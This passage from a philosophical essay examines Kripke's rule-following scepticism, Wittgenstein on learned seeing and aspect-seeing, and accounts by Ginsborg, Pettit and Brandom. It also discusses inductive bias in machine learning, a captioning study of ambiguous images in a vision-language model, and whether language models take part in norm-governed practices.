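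Warren admits that his conditions may fail to exclude some errors. Berg thinks this admission undermines Warren's theory, because an error is an error only relative to what the speaker meant, and on that theory her dispositions in normal conditions determine what she meant.

Guardo asks why these dispositions should settle what the rule requires, even if they match addition perfectly. Jones has a disposition to answer 125 when sober, and she may at the same time have one to answer 5 when on LSD. Warren cannot say that the sober answer counts because it is correct, since correctness is what he set out to explain. Guardo compares this with the claim in neuroscience that general knowledge is stored in the neocortex. Neuroscientists can support that claim with evidence from brain scans and patients with brain lesions, and they can sketch how the neocortex stores this knowledge. Guardo finds nothing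 similar to connect "she would say this when sober" with "this is correct". His objection is the more damaging of the two, because adding conditions on dispositions would not answer it.

### Natural properties and regular continuations

David Lewis looked partly outside the speaker for what fixes a word's meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, he held that for any set of actual and possible things there is a property that exactly those things have. So there is a property of being green and another of being "grue", which a thing has if it is green before a certain date and blue from then on. A speaker's past use of "green" may fit both. But Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which is much more natural than being either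 negatively charged or part of a spoon.

*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) answers Kripke by holding that where use leaves several candidate meanings open, the speaker means the most natural one. Adding is more natural than quadding, which Lewis calls "worse by a disjunction". Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds does something different, and nothing in the speaker amounts to an intention to do something different.

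This may seem to depend on which words we start with. Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", paired it with "bleen", for things that are blue before the date and green from then on. Someone brought up on these two words would define green as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards", and would think that green was the disjunctive property. Lewis can reply that naturalness belongs to the world, not to a vocabulary. But he explained natural properties by their role in similarity and laws of nature, and Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both these properties and mathematical functions such as plus.

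Another objection is that Jones knows 125 fits what she means without comparing functions for naturalness. This objection seems weaker, because what makes it true that she meant plus need not be what she relies on when she says so. Crispin Wright would still object, since he thinks an answer to the sceptic must explain how people know so easily what they mean.

James Shaw (2023) wants to keep Lewis's insight without his metaphysics. According to Shaw, Jones means addition because addition is "the most regular and uniform continuation" of people's clearly good uses of the sign. He takes "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses. The sceptic will ask what fixes the meaning of "uniform". Shaw can answer that the uniformity of the continuation itself fixes what Jones means, whatever anyone means by the word "uniform".

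The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 is a harder case for Shaw. The pupil too believes he is going on in the same way. He is wrong by everyday standards, but those are the standards of people who react differently from him, and Shaw needs a reason why those standards should settle what the pupil means by his sign. Shaw also starts from clearly good uses, and so assumes that some uses are already correct.

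### Meaning as a basic fact

Perhaps it is a fact of its own kind that Jones meant plus, and nobody can reduce it to feelings, dispositions or anything else. Kripke called this suggestion desperate. He thought it left the state of meaning plus completely mysterious, and he could not see how a finite state of mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

Boghossian replies that Kripke needed to show that something is wrong with the very idea of such a state, but never did. McDowell would add that we need to rule out deviant interpretations of a state of mind only if understanding always consists in interpreting, which he denies. Miller follows McDowell and treats it as a basic fact about Jones that her intention concerns addition rather than quaddition.

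If that is right, the theory can answer Kripke's three objections. Jones's intention covers numbers that she could never read, Smith's 28 conflicts with what she intends, and 125 is what Jones should say if she wants to do as she intended. But the theory gets these results by assuming that intentions can be about addition. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* asks what makes such standards of correctness possible.

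Wright proposes that what a person intends depends on her own best judgement about what she intends, and he extends the idea to meaning. This would explain why people have authority over what they mean. But judgements have contents too, and the sceptic can ask what makes a particular judgement a judgement about plus. Because Wright takes the notion of judgement as basic, his account of meaning relies on judgements whose content it leaves unexplained.

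### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke rejected the conclusion that nobody ever means anything, calling it "insane and intolerable". On Wittgenstein's behalf, he offered a "sceptical solution", which concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded and tries to make sense of talk about meaning without one. He asks when people are entitled to say "Jones means addition by '+'", and why saying it is useful. They may say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple sums, and if her wrong answers look like slips in a familiar procedure, which an answer of 5 for 68 + 57 does not. Saying it is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs to know whether the grocer counts as she does.

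Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Miller think that such a solution undermines itself. Kripke gives a condition under which people may say that Jones means addition. That condition is itself a rule, so something has to make it that rule rather than a quus-like variant that allows people to say this until next year and requires them to deny it afterwards. If there are no facts about what rules require, there are no facts about when people may say what Jones means.

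George Wilson avoids this by reading Kripke less radically. He thinks Kripke rejects only one picture of facts about meaning, in which a speaker first singles out a property and then makes it the standard for her word, so ordinary facts about meaning would remain. Miller objects that the facts Wilson keeps are open to the sceptic's original challenge.

Appealing to a community does not obviously help. Wright (1984) holds that a community ultimately does no better than a person on her own at securing objective meaning. Nobody in Jones's community can add ten-billion-digit numbers either, and a whole community could forget to carry. This is an objection to the view that 125 is correct because people agree on it, but Kripke does not hold that view. He uses agreement to explain when people may say that Jones means addition, and treats the sum itself as a matter of arithmetic.

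### Why the sceptic favours neither model

The sceptic poses the same problem for learned seeing as for the consulting model. Suppose training has taught Jones to take "+" in a particular way at once, without consulting anything. All her training examples had numbers below 57, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she takes the sign as plus and not as quus. If Jones cites the answers she would give, she is appealing to a disposition and faces Kripke's three objections. If she says she just sees the sign as meaning plus, she is treating this as a basic fact. Answering immediately does not help her, since someone who meant quus could say 5 just as fast.

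A defender of the consulting model has the same choices. He can say that Jones's stored instruction has its meaning as a basic fact, or that it means the most natural function that fits her use of it. But he can no longer say that the instruction settles the correct answer by itself.

### Learners with built-in preferences

A version of this problem arises in learning theory, the mathematical study of how to generalise from examples. The formula that matches the squares of 1 to 4 and then gives 49 is one case of a general method. If a function f fits examples with inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₖ, so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₖ) for every number c, because the added term is zero at each of those inputs. Infinitely many functions will therefore still fit, however many examples a teacher adds.

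A smaller case shows why this matters for prediction. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and there are 256 ways to sort these sets into "accept" and "reject". After a learner has seen how five sets are sorted, eight of the 256 ways still fit. Each of the three remaining sets is accepted under four of those ways and rejected under the other four, so a learner with no preference among the eight ways has no basis for predicting how any remaining set will be sorted.

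Every learner that generalises has preferences, which researchers call inductive biases. Three programs might receive the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the numbers 1 to 4, and then have to give a value for 5. All three fit the examples perfectly, but they give different answers. One picks the polynomial of lowest degree and gives 25. Another joins the points with straight lines, extends the last line and gives 23. The third copies the value of the nearest example and gives 16.

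Neural networks also have such biases, for instance from their architecture and the form in which they receive numbers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher attribute most of one network's improvement on longer additions to a bias they had supplied.

A learner's bias explains which function it learns, but not why that function is correct. The pupil who writes 1004 also has a built-in preference, and he has learned the function it selects. This seldom causes trouble in machine learning, because the designers decide in advance that the network should learn addition and grade its answers by that standard. Kripke's question is what makes it true that they had addition in mind and not quus.

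A learner given endless examples can settle on the right function without ever being able to rule out the alternatives. Theorists say that a learner identifies a function "in the limit" if it changes its guess only finitely many times and then stays with the right one. A learner might have to find out whether a sign stands for plus or for some version of quus, with 57 or another number as the threshold. It guesses plus until it meets an answer of 5 that is not the sum. Then it guesses quus, with the larger of the two numbers in that example as the threshold, and lowers the threshold whenever a later example requires it. If every pair of numbers eventually turns up, the learner will end with the right function. If that function is plus, its guess was right from the start, but it could never rule out a later answer of 5 that was not the sum.

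Barman and colleagues reply that results like this assume terms keep a constant meaning as the sequence of examples grows, which the sceptic disputes. The learner succeeds only if "+" stands for the same function throughout, in "2 + 2 = 4" near the beginning and in "68 + 57 = 125" much later. If nothing about the people who supply the examples makes this so, the learner has no right function to settle on, however many examples it receives.

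## Following a rule by learned seeing

If people apply some signs without putting other signs in their place, something else must connect the sign to what they do. In §198 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein suggests that training does this. An imagined critic asks how a rule can teach him what to do at this point, since anything he does will fit the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that an interpretation "hangs in the air together with what it interprets", and asks what a signpost has to do with his actions. One connection, he says, is that he was trained to react to this sign in a particular way, and now does so.

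Wittgenstein concludes in §201 that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People show this grasp in what we call following the rule and going against it in particular cases. For example, a walker who grasps a signpost takes the left-hand path when the arm points left. She calls back a friend who goes right, and if she finds the post lying in a ditch, she does not try to follow it. She may have nothing to add if someone asks what the signpost means.

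"Learned seeing" is a label for this capacity, not Wittgenstein's own term. "Seeing" is used loosely, because people understand spoken orders just as directly.

§208 describes teaching that could produce such a capacity. The teacher continues an ornamental pattern or a row of dots, and the pupil does the same after him. The teacher lets him go on or holds him back, with expressions of agreement, rejection or encouragement. In §210 Wittgenstein says that he gives the pupil every explanation he can give himself. He denies that the teacher has something further in mind which the pupil must guess from the examples.

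### Obeying blindly

In §219 Wittgenstein writes, "When I follow the rule, I do not choose," and then adds that he obeys the rule blindly. A person who obeys blindly in this sense does not choose among several ways of taking the rule. She may still be paying attention, looking hard at the last number she wrote or noticing a slip and correcting it.

She also needs no reason for taking the rule as she does. In §212 Wittgenstein imagines that when someone he fears orders him to continue a series, he acts quickly and with perfect assurance, untroubled by his lack of reasons.

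In §213, Wittgenstein objects to the idea that an intuition makes the choice for the follower at each step. If intuition is an inner voice, the follower would have to know how to follow it, and it could mislead him as well as guide him right. Also, a person who needs an intuition to continue 1, 2, 3, 4 would need one to continue 2, 2, 2, 2.

### Reflexes, guesses and fast interpretations

Ginsborg says that people see a pointing gesture as calling for them to look that way, whereas a reflex would merely make them look. A critic may still suspect that learned seeing is only a new name for a reflex. Suppose a man stretches out his arm and a woman turns to look where his finger points. One way to test whether her response was a reflex is to tell her that he was only stretching. She will say that she misunderstood him, and she may not turn the next time. If a puff of air had made her blink, she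 would have no misunderstanding to admit, and she would blink at the next puff too.

Guessing also differs from learned seeing. In §210, guessing what a teacher means involves having several interpretations come to mind and picking one. Suppose a series begins 1, 2, 4. The next number could be 8, if each number is double the last, or 7, if the steps grow by one each time. Someone who notices both possibilities and writes 8 has guessed, and could ask the teacher which he meant. The ordinary pupil who has reached 1000 in the "+2" series has no such question to ask, since he need not have had a doubt just because one may have been possible.

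Learned seeing is hard to tell from very fast interpretation, because the two look the same from outside and may feel the same. An experimenter can separate them by interfering with the intermediate step that interpretation requires. If the builder's assistant now fetches each stone without pausing, the builder could secretly swap the pictures of the block and the pillar in the assistant's table. When the builder then calls for a block, the assistant will bring a pillar if he still glances at the table, however quickly, and a block if he has stopped using it. The builder cannot swap the pictures in a table the assistant has memorised, and neither the assistant's speed nor his sincere report that he looked nothing up shows whether he is still using it. An experimenter would have to disturb his memory of the table and see whether he still fetched the right stones.

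### The duck-rabbit

Wittgenstein's longest discussion of seeing something in a particular way is in section xi of the later notes that earlier editions called Part II of *Philosophical Investigations*. The editors of the fourth edition print these notes under a separate title and warn that they are work in progress.

The best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a line drawing of a head with two long shapes on one side that can be seen as a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. Someone who has seen only a duck may suddenly exclaim that it is a rabbit, though nothing on the paper has changed. Wittgenstein says an aspect has lit up for her. At that moment she perceives a relation between the drawing and other things, rather than a property of the drawing such as its colour.

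He asks whether she sees something different or only interprets what she sees in a different way, and he is inclined to say that she sees something different. He writes that interpreting is doing something, while seeing is a state. When we interpret, we form hypotheses that may prove false. An archaeologist who says that a worn carving probably shows a rabbit could be wrong. Someone who says "Now I see it as a rabbit" of the drawing is not offering a hypothesis about what the artist intended.

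The contrast between a state and an act suits the model of learned seeing well. But Wittgenstein does not equate following a rule with seeing-as, and some of his remarks count against doing so. He says that he can try to see the letter F as a gallows but cannot try to see it as an F. Seeing-as means seeing something under one aspect among several, and a reader who comes across an F in a word has no other aspect in view. Wittgenstein also says that seeing an aspect is subject to the will, so it makes sense to order someone to see a figure in a certain way, whereas the person in §219 who follows a rule does not choose.

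Wittgenstein goes further in his remarks on a triangle, which a person can see first with one corner as the apex and then with another. He says that this experience rests on "the mastery of a technique", and that the words "Now I am seeing this as the apex" can mean nothing yet to a learner who has only just met the concepts of apex and base. The learner must first be able to use the figure in certain ways. If seeing-as made people able to use signs, it would have to come before that ability.

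### Meaning-blindness

Several readers, including Stephen Mulhall, still connect the two topics. Nachtomy and Blank (2015) develop Mulhall's reading in *Wittgenstein on Aspect Blindness and Meaning Blindness*. They distinguish the moment when an aspect strikes someone from the long period in which she goes on seeing it. Wittgenstein once called these the acute and chronic phases. Someone learning a foreign script may be struck that a squiggle is a letter. Later she sees it as that letter every time without noticing that she does, much as someone practised in algebra sees 2a + 3b as two products. On this view, much ordinary reading is aspect-seeing that nobody notices, because people become conscious of an aspect only when it changes. Nachtomy and Blank also quote a manuscript in which Wittgenstein writes that "a new rule is a new way of seeing things", but they admit that the texts are far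 from decisive.

In *Wittgenstein and the path of learning*, Michael Luntley reaches a related view by considering how children learn. He defends an individualistic reading of Wittgenstein against scholars who hold that a child learns by being drawn into a social practice. He thinks training works together with abilities the child already has, such as attending to an object or a shape and taking a teacher's pointing as a prompt to attend to it. His account relies more on attention than on the sudden switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the same drawing.

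If following a rule depends on seeing aspects, someone who cannot see them should have great trouble with language. Wittgenstein imagines such people and calls them aspect-blind. An aspect-blind man can pick out the figures that contain a black cross, and he may recognise a line drawing of a cube as a plan of a cube, but the drawing never switches for him from one aspect to another. Wittgenstein says the concept matters because it is connected with experiencing the meaning of a word. He asks what someone would be missing if they could not say the word "till" and mean it as a verb, or if a word did not turn into mere sound for them after ten repetitions. In other notes he calls this condition meaning-blindness.

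Nachtomy and Blank think that a meaning-blind person would lose a lot. They cite a note in which Wittgenstein calls anyone meaning-blind who cannot learn to use the words "to see the sign as an arrow", and they infer that such a person could not use an arrow to find the way. But this does not follow, because he might turn the right way at every arrow, just as the aspect-blind man can use the plan of a cube, and be baffled only when asked to try to see three strokes as an arrow.

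Nachtomy and Blank report that Joachim Schulte reads the remarks much more narrowly, taking meaning-blindness to be a lack of refined aesthetic sensitivity. Wittgenstein compares aspect-blindness to lacking a musical ear, and says that a meaning-blind pianist would not understand Schumann's direction to play a passage as if from far away. Some remarks suggest a wider loss. Wittgenstein says that it would be hard to give rules for words like "this", "that", "will" and "shall", and that people feel how to use them, as they might recognise a face. But these remarks do not suffice to show that a meaning-blind person could not follow rules. The model of learned seeing does not depend on that claim, because it can use the contrast between a state and an act without requiring any special experience.

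### Ambiguous pictures in a vision-language model

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, used the duck-rabbit and similar pictures to study LLaVA-1.6-7B, a vision-language model, which joins a language model to a vision network that turns pictures into numbers the language model can use. Agate had it describe each of 83 ambiguous pictures 40 times. With neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?", its descriptions of 38 pictures mostly favoured one aspect, while its descriptions of ten others almost never named either aspect. For example, it described a Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing that people can see from above or from below, simply as a drawing of a cube. When Agate asked "Is this an X or a Y?" about those ten pictures, the model committed to an answer for all of them.

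Agate also looked inside the vision network for features, patterns of activity that went with one aspect and not the other. In 50 of the 69 pictures that allowed the comparison, including all 12 duck-rabbits, the features for both aspects were active at once. The threshold for "active" was lenient. Rabbit features counted as active if they exceeded their median level in pictures that showed only a duck. About half of those duck pictures would also pass that test, but it is still unlikely that all 12 duck-rabbits passed by chance.

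When Agate boosted the rabbit features, a third of the model's captions for the duck-rabbits described a rabbit. The same method never got the model to say whether an ambiguous picture of a woman showed a young or an old one. Agate concludes that this model settles on an aspect after the vision network has processed the picture, in the part that produces language. The failure with the pictures of women is fairly weak evidence for this, since the boost may have been the wrong one, and Agate studied only one model with one set of features.

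Agate claims only that the two kinds of prompt track the distinction between seeing and seeing-as, not that LLaVA has experiences of seeing aspects. Even this claim seems too strong, because the question "What is in this image?" does not require a choice between aspects, and a person who could see the cube both ways might well answer "a cube". The experiment also does not show whether LLaVA's language part makes anything like an interpretation before it answers.

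### Ginsborg's primitive normativity

A trained parrot also responds to signs without interpreting them, so the model needs to explain how a person who follows a rule differs from the parrot. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, imagines a child who has learned to count by twos only by listening to other people and joining in. After 40 the child says 42, and someone asks whether she should have said 43. She cannot answer that she is adding two, because she may not know what adding is, or what the step from 40 to 42 has in common with the step from 38 to 40. But the question surprises her, and she insists that 42 comes next, or belongs there. Ginsborg uses the term "primitive normativity" for the child's sense that 42 is appropriate to what came before, which does not depend on her having already grasped a rule.

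Ginsborg allows that the child resembles the parrot in other ways. Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to say "green" using objects that are all green, opaque and inedible. The parrot will typically go on to say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. Its training explains why it says "green" and not "grün", and its nature explains why it applies the word by colour. In the same way, training and human nature together explain why the child says 42. Unlike the parrot, she takes her answer to be appropriate, but this attitude does not cause her to say 42. The answer strikes her as right because her nature leads her to 42 and not to 43.

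This lets Ginsborg answer Kripke's sceptic by adding something to a theory of dispositions. On her account, Jones means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum and, each time, to take her answer as fitting her earlier uses of the sign. Suppose she forgets to carry and says that 68 + 57 is 115. She has said something other than what she is disposed to regard as appropriate, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make her answer a mistake. Salt that fails to dissolve, by contrast, has not made a mistake, even though it is disposed to dissolve.

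Ginsborg applies the same idea to the pupil in §185. On her reading, 1002 is correct because it fits what he wrote before. She argues that if Wittgenstein had wanted an example of someone applying a rule over and over, he could have had the pupil double each number in turn. In the "+2" series, each number instead continues from the one before. She compares this to a clapping game, in which a one-year-old can learn to clap after an adult does, well before the child could grasp a rule about clapping.

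Someone might reply that even these children follow a rule, namely to do the same as before. Ginsborg answers that children learn the word "same" from examples, like other words, and have to know how to go on from those examples before they can grasp a rule that contains the word.

### Objections to Ginsborg

The pupil thinks that 1004 fits, and a child who says 43 after 40 could be just as convinced. Ginsborg denies that this makes the child's answer as good as 42. She thinks our intuition that 42 fits, and 43 does not, outweighs the thought that someone could have had the opposite intuition. She holds this view even when the unusual answer follows a good rule. For example, a child might continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126 and 128, the numbers on either side of the Mersenne primes 31 and 127. In her view, that child would owe us an explanation, whereas one who said 10 would not. Her position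 is consistent, but it will persuade only people who share the intuition, and the pupil does not share it.

Adrian Haddock worries that the account leads to a regress. If a child must recognise correct uses of "same" before she can grasp what the word means, it seems she must also recognise correct uses of "correct" before she can grasp what that word means. Ginsborg replies that children do not learn "right" and "wrong" as they learn "red". A teacher says "That's right" in an encouraging tone and lets the child carry on, or says "No!" and holds her back. The child does not have to learn what these signs mean, just as she does not have to learn which way to look when someone points.

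The reply stops the regress, but a dog can also learn to stop at "No!", and this does not show that the dog thinks it has done something incorrect. The child's sense that 42 belongs might likewise be only pleasure at the prospect of approval. Ginsborg admits that she cannot definitively rule this out. She prefers her own description mainly because it offers a way to answer Kripke.

Claudine Verheggen objects that the account does not explain, as Ginsborg wants it to, how a child first comes to grasp the meaning of an expression. An explanation would be valuable, because Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept. According to his argument, as set out in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* (Thornton, 2021), learning a concept is a rational process, and the only plausible candidate for such a process is testing hypotheses. To learn the concept green, a child would have to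 test the hypothesis that it applies to green things, but she could not entertain that hypothesis without already having the concept. Learned seeing offers a way out, because a child who goes on from examples need not be testing a hypothesis about what the examples have in common.

Whether Ginsborg can take this way out depends on what the child has in mind. Thornton finds two possibilities in Ginsborg's description. The child may have no conception of what her steps have in common, in which case it is hard to see how her sense that each one fits brings her closer to the concept of adding two. Or she may have a local conception, which she could express only by giving examples and showing that it goes "like this". Thornton prefers this second version, which would be real progress towards the concept, but he thinks Ginsborg has to hold the first. The local conception creates a problem for Ginsborg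 because, if "like this" expresses a rule, Kripke's sceptic can ask which rule it expresses.

Ginsborg could answer Verheggen that there is no further step to explain. On her account, a child who reliably counts by twos, and takes each number as fitting, thereby grasps the rule in an undemanding sense. Alexander Miller, in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, sees no reason to prefer her account to views like McDowell's, which treat meaning as basic. The best reason to prefer hers would be that it explains how children learn, so the case for it depends largely on whether this answer to Verheggen succeeds.

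### New cases, illusions and definitions

A trained capacity has to extend beyond the examples used in training. In *Wittgenstein, Seeing-as, and Novelty*, Child asks whether seeing-as has a special connection with novelty that is missing when people apply familiar concepts in straightforward cases. Writing 20006 after 20004 is new only in a limited sense, because even if the numbers may be new to the pupil, they look very much like the ones he practised on.

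A change of notation is a harder test of the learned-seeing model. Suppose that someone who has only ever counted in ordinary numerals has to continue the "+2" series in binary. She has reached 1000, the binary numeral for eight. Her training would lead her to write 1002, but binary uses only the digits 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 1010. She can work this out if someone explains what the columns stand for and that the binary numeral for two is 10. A defender of learned seeing can point out that she still adds each column without consulting anything. But she reached the new case through an explanation of what the signs mean, as the consulting model would predict.

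People can also have a sense of meaning where there is nothing to understand. Wittgenstein says he can imagine an arbitrary squiggle to be a letter of some foreign alphabet, perhaps one that a child has written clumsily or an official has decorated with flourishes. How he sees it depends on the story he makes up, but no story gives it a use. A person can likewise understand a word without feeling its meaning. Wittgenstein imagines agreeing with someone that "tower" will mean bank. When the other man hears "Now go to the tower!", he goes to the bank, although the word feels strange to him and has not yet "absorbed" its meaning. A feeling of meaning is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for following a rule. Defenders of learned seeing do better to identify it with what training enables a person to do.

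In a subtler illusion that Ginsborg allows for, Jones now means quus by "+" without realising it. She answers 5 to 68 + 57 and has the sense that this fits her earlier answers. Her answer is correct by what she now means, but according to Ginsborg, 125 fits what she did before and 5 does not. So even on this account, an answer can seem to fit without fitting, and the pupil's confidence in 1004 does not make it right.

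A person who learns a rule from a definition alone has no earlier uses to go on from. Someone who reads Kripke's definition of ⊕ for the first time can work out at once that 60 ⊕ 3 is 5, but the answer does not strike her as fitting anything she has done with the sign before. Ginsborg concedes in a footnote that her account does not cover such cases. On her view, meaning quaddition then consists in having stipulated that the sign means this, and perhaps in being disposed to use it accordingly. Ginsborg considers the case atypical because nobody could come to mean quaddition except by stipulation. Although quaddition is odd, learning from a definition is common among adults, who learn the rule for castling, the thresholds for income tax and much of their mathematics at least partly in this way.

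Training still matters in these cases, because the reader has to understand the definition's "+", "less than" and "otherwise" in the usual way, and she cannot have learned all her words from definitions. With practice, she may also rely on the definition less. In her first few exercises, she checks whether either number reaches 57 and looks back at the page to see what to write. After a few hundred, she may see 60 ⊕ 3 and write 5 straight away.

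## What a practice adds to training

A pigeon trained to peck only at triangular doors for food will peck at triangular doors of new colours straight away, without interpreting anything. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit argues that the pigeon is still not following a rule. Training leaves a representation of the pattern in the pigeon, but the pigeon cannot consult it. It can take a particular door to be triangular, but it cannot attend to triangularity itself and try to apply it correctly.

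Pettit then imagines creatures like us who cannot yet follow rules but have a word, "tigroo", for a kind of animal. Each of them says "tigroo" when her training prompts her to. If two of them disagree about an animal, neither has a reason to think that anyone has made a mistake, and they may just walk away. One of them might adopt her own rule of saying "tigroo" of whatever strikes her as a tigroo. But she could never break it, because the reaction that prompts the word would also guarantee that the word was right. Wittgenstein makes a similar point in §202 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where he writes that nobody can follow a rule "privately", because thinking one was following it would then be the same as following it.

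On Pettit's account, teaching makes the difference. A teacher and a learner both assume that there is one kind of animal for them to recognise. When they disagree, each concludes that one of them has made a mistake and looks for a cause, such as distance or colour-blindness. They may ask other people and side with the majority, but they do so to find out what the animal is, not just to end the disagreement.

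This doesn't require constant checking. Pettit compares a practised rule-follower to a cowboy who lets his cattle follow their noses and steps in only when one strays. Someone who takes a pepper for a tomato out of habit will think again when he bites into it. So learned seeing can still explain the immediate response, as long as the person is also ready to treat that response as a mistake.

### The parts of a practice

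A practice is a regular, taught activity in which participants can correct uses. Wittgenstein introduces regularity in §199, where he denies that there could have been only one occasion on which only one person followed a rule. He says that giving orders and playing chess are customs. He does not mean that people must have applied every rule many times. In §204 he allows that he could invent a game that nobody ever plays, but asks whether this would be possible if mankind had never played any games.

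An example in §237 connects regularity with teaching. A man runs one point of a pair of compasses along a line, which serves him as a rule, while the other point draws a second line. He keeps opening and closing the compasses, apparently with great precision, and watches the first line as if it determined what he did. Onlookers can find no regularity in his movements, so they cannot learn his way of following the line from him or tell whether he has made a mistake.

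People who share a practice also agree in most of their judgments. In §240 Wittgenstein observes that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule. In §241 an imagined critic asks whether human agreement then decides what is true. Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this is not an agreement in opinions. His example in §242 is measuring. If people measured the same table with the same tape and got 80 centimetres, then 65, then 112, and this happened with everything they measured, they would have no method of measuring length. Measuring therefore requires agreement in results, but the length of a particular table is determined by applying the tape to it, not by people agreeing on a figure.

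### The two-minute calculators

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines a god creating a country in the middle of a wilderness. The country exists for two minutes and exactly reproduces part of England, with everything going on there. Children are in school, and one man is doing just what a mathematician in England does when he calculates. Wittgenstein asks whether we should say that this man is calculating.

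Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, quotes the passage and takes it to be obvious that the man does not calculate, because he does not belong to the practice of mathematics. But Wittgenstein only asks whether the man is calculating, and then asks whether we could imagine a past and a continuation that would make us call the process something quite different.

Suppose a man in the wilderness exists for only two minutes and writes "68 + 57 = 125". His counterpart in England learned to add at school and will use the result to order bricks. In another country, people might copy rows of such marks from pattern books to decorate their walls. The man's writing is consistent with both adding and copying a decoration, and he has no past or future that could settle which he is doing.

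But he has a brain exactly like the Englishman's, and if his country had lasted, he would have gone on to order the bricks. Anyone who explains meaning by dispositions should therefore say that he is calculating. Someone who denies this must hold that a person's actual history also matters. Donald Davidson held this about his own example, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact double of him. The double makes all the right sounds, but according to Davidson it means nothing by them, because it never learned them in any setting.

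The two-minute country has many people who all agree with one another, and two minutes is long enough for a teacher there to tell a child that 7 × 8 is not 54. So if the man is not calculating, the reason cannot be that he is alone. The example bears on whether following a rule requires time and a history, but it gives little support to the view that it requires other people.

### Does a rule-follower need other people?

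Norman Malcolm held that a rule exists only where a community shares it. He starts from the difference between following a rule and only seeming to. A woman who has been alone since birth can compare her latest answer only with her own impression of what is right. If she lived in a community, the settled agreement of the others would give her a standard she could fail to meet. On this view, she could make regular marks alone but could not follow a rule.

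A whole community can make the same mistake, such as forgetting to carry when it adds. Pettit allows for this by treating agreement mainly as evidence of who is right. If everyone else sees a coat as green, the person who sees it as brown is more likely to have the defective eyes. The majority is bound to be right only about matters of convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box. On other matters, a whole generation can be wrong. Pettit cites a suggestion that people missed the colour violet until human eyesight became more sensitive to it, which would explain why painters began to use it only in the 1860s.

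Kripke's version is weaker than Malcolm's. He allows that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, may follow rules, but adds that when we say so, we take Crusoe into our community and apply our own criteria to him.

Davidson thought that a speaker needs at least one other person, but that the two need not share a language or use words in the same way. When a child says "table", the causes of her response include the table, the light it reflects and the pattern on her retinas. If we consider her alone, nothing singles out the table as what she is responding to. But if her mother also responds to the table, and each notices the other's response, the two chains of causes meet at the table. Davidson called this triangulation. It also makes error possible, since one of them may respond when the other does not.

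Two animals hunting the same prey fit much of this description. The crossing point also leaves open whether "table" means table, furniture or brown thing. Claudine Verheggen, who defends a version of Davidson's argument, accepts that causes alone cannot settle this. The speakers have to settle it themselves by talking to each other about the things around them. Her account therefore explains meaning by appealing to people who already mean something. She does not regard this as a defect, because she does not try to reduce meaning to anything else.

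Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker deny that a rule-follower needs anybody else. They read §199 and §202 as requiring many occasions rather than many people. They take a "private" rule to be one that nobody else could understand, rather than one that only one person happens to follow. In §243 Wittgenstein himself imagines people who speak only in monologue, and an explorer who translates what they say.

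Suppose a castaway who has never met anyone cuts a notch for each day and draws a line after every seventh. Later she finds a group with only six notches. It had seemed right when she drew the line, but she now treats it as wrong and adds a notch. Simon Blackburn argues that a community has no resource for correcting mistakes that such a person lacks. He compares its members to one person at different times, who can check her earlier work just as one member can check another's.

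Malcolm could object that the castaway may misremember her own rule, but a community can misremember too, so the objection doesn't favour either side. Pettit grants in a footnote that a solitary creature could conceivably notice that its responses vary, discover what interferes with them and try to allow for it, though he thinks this hardly likely. His concession seems right, so other people are the normal source of correction but probably not a logically necessary one.

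### Brandom's scorekeepers

Robert Brandom gives a more detailed account of what people do when they hold one another to a standard. On his view, asserting something is undertaking a commitment, and understanding an assertion is keeping track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. He calls this tracking "scorekeeping".

Suppose Ann says that a curtain is red. Ben now counts her as committed to the claim that it is coloured, and would object if she added that it was green all over. He also counts her as entitled to her claim, since she is looking at the curtain. Then he notices that the only lamp in the room has a red bulb. Ann is still committed to her claim, but Ben no longer thinks she is entitled to it, and he can ask her for a better reason. She keeps track of his commitments and entitlements in the same way.

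Brandom wanted to avoid the regress of interpretations, but he also denied that rules are just regularities in behaviour, since any finite stretch of behaviour fits too many regularities. He therefore located rules in what people treat as correct.

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2003 that the problem about finite behaviour returns. Ben and everyone he knows have assessed only finitely many sums, and their approvals fit quus as well as addition. Brandom can reply that only correct assessments count. He would then be using correctness to explain correctness, but he accepts this because he holds that norms cannot be fully explained in non-normative terms. His account describes well what it is to take part in a practice, but it does not supply the fact that Kripke's sceptic asked for.

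### The case against language models

Enzo Fenoglio applies Brandom's account to language models in *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026). When a person converses with a model, he argues, only the person keeps score and decides whether an output is correct. People are responsible if someone acts on the output, and an output that nobody reads has no standing. An answer can be wrong, but the error is not the model's mistake, because the model undertook no commitment.

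Fenoglio says this holds however capable models become. He argues that to participate in a practice is to hold a position in which others can challenge and sanction what you say. No evidence about a model's behaviour, in his view, could show that it holds that position. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

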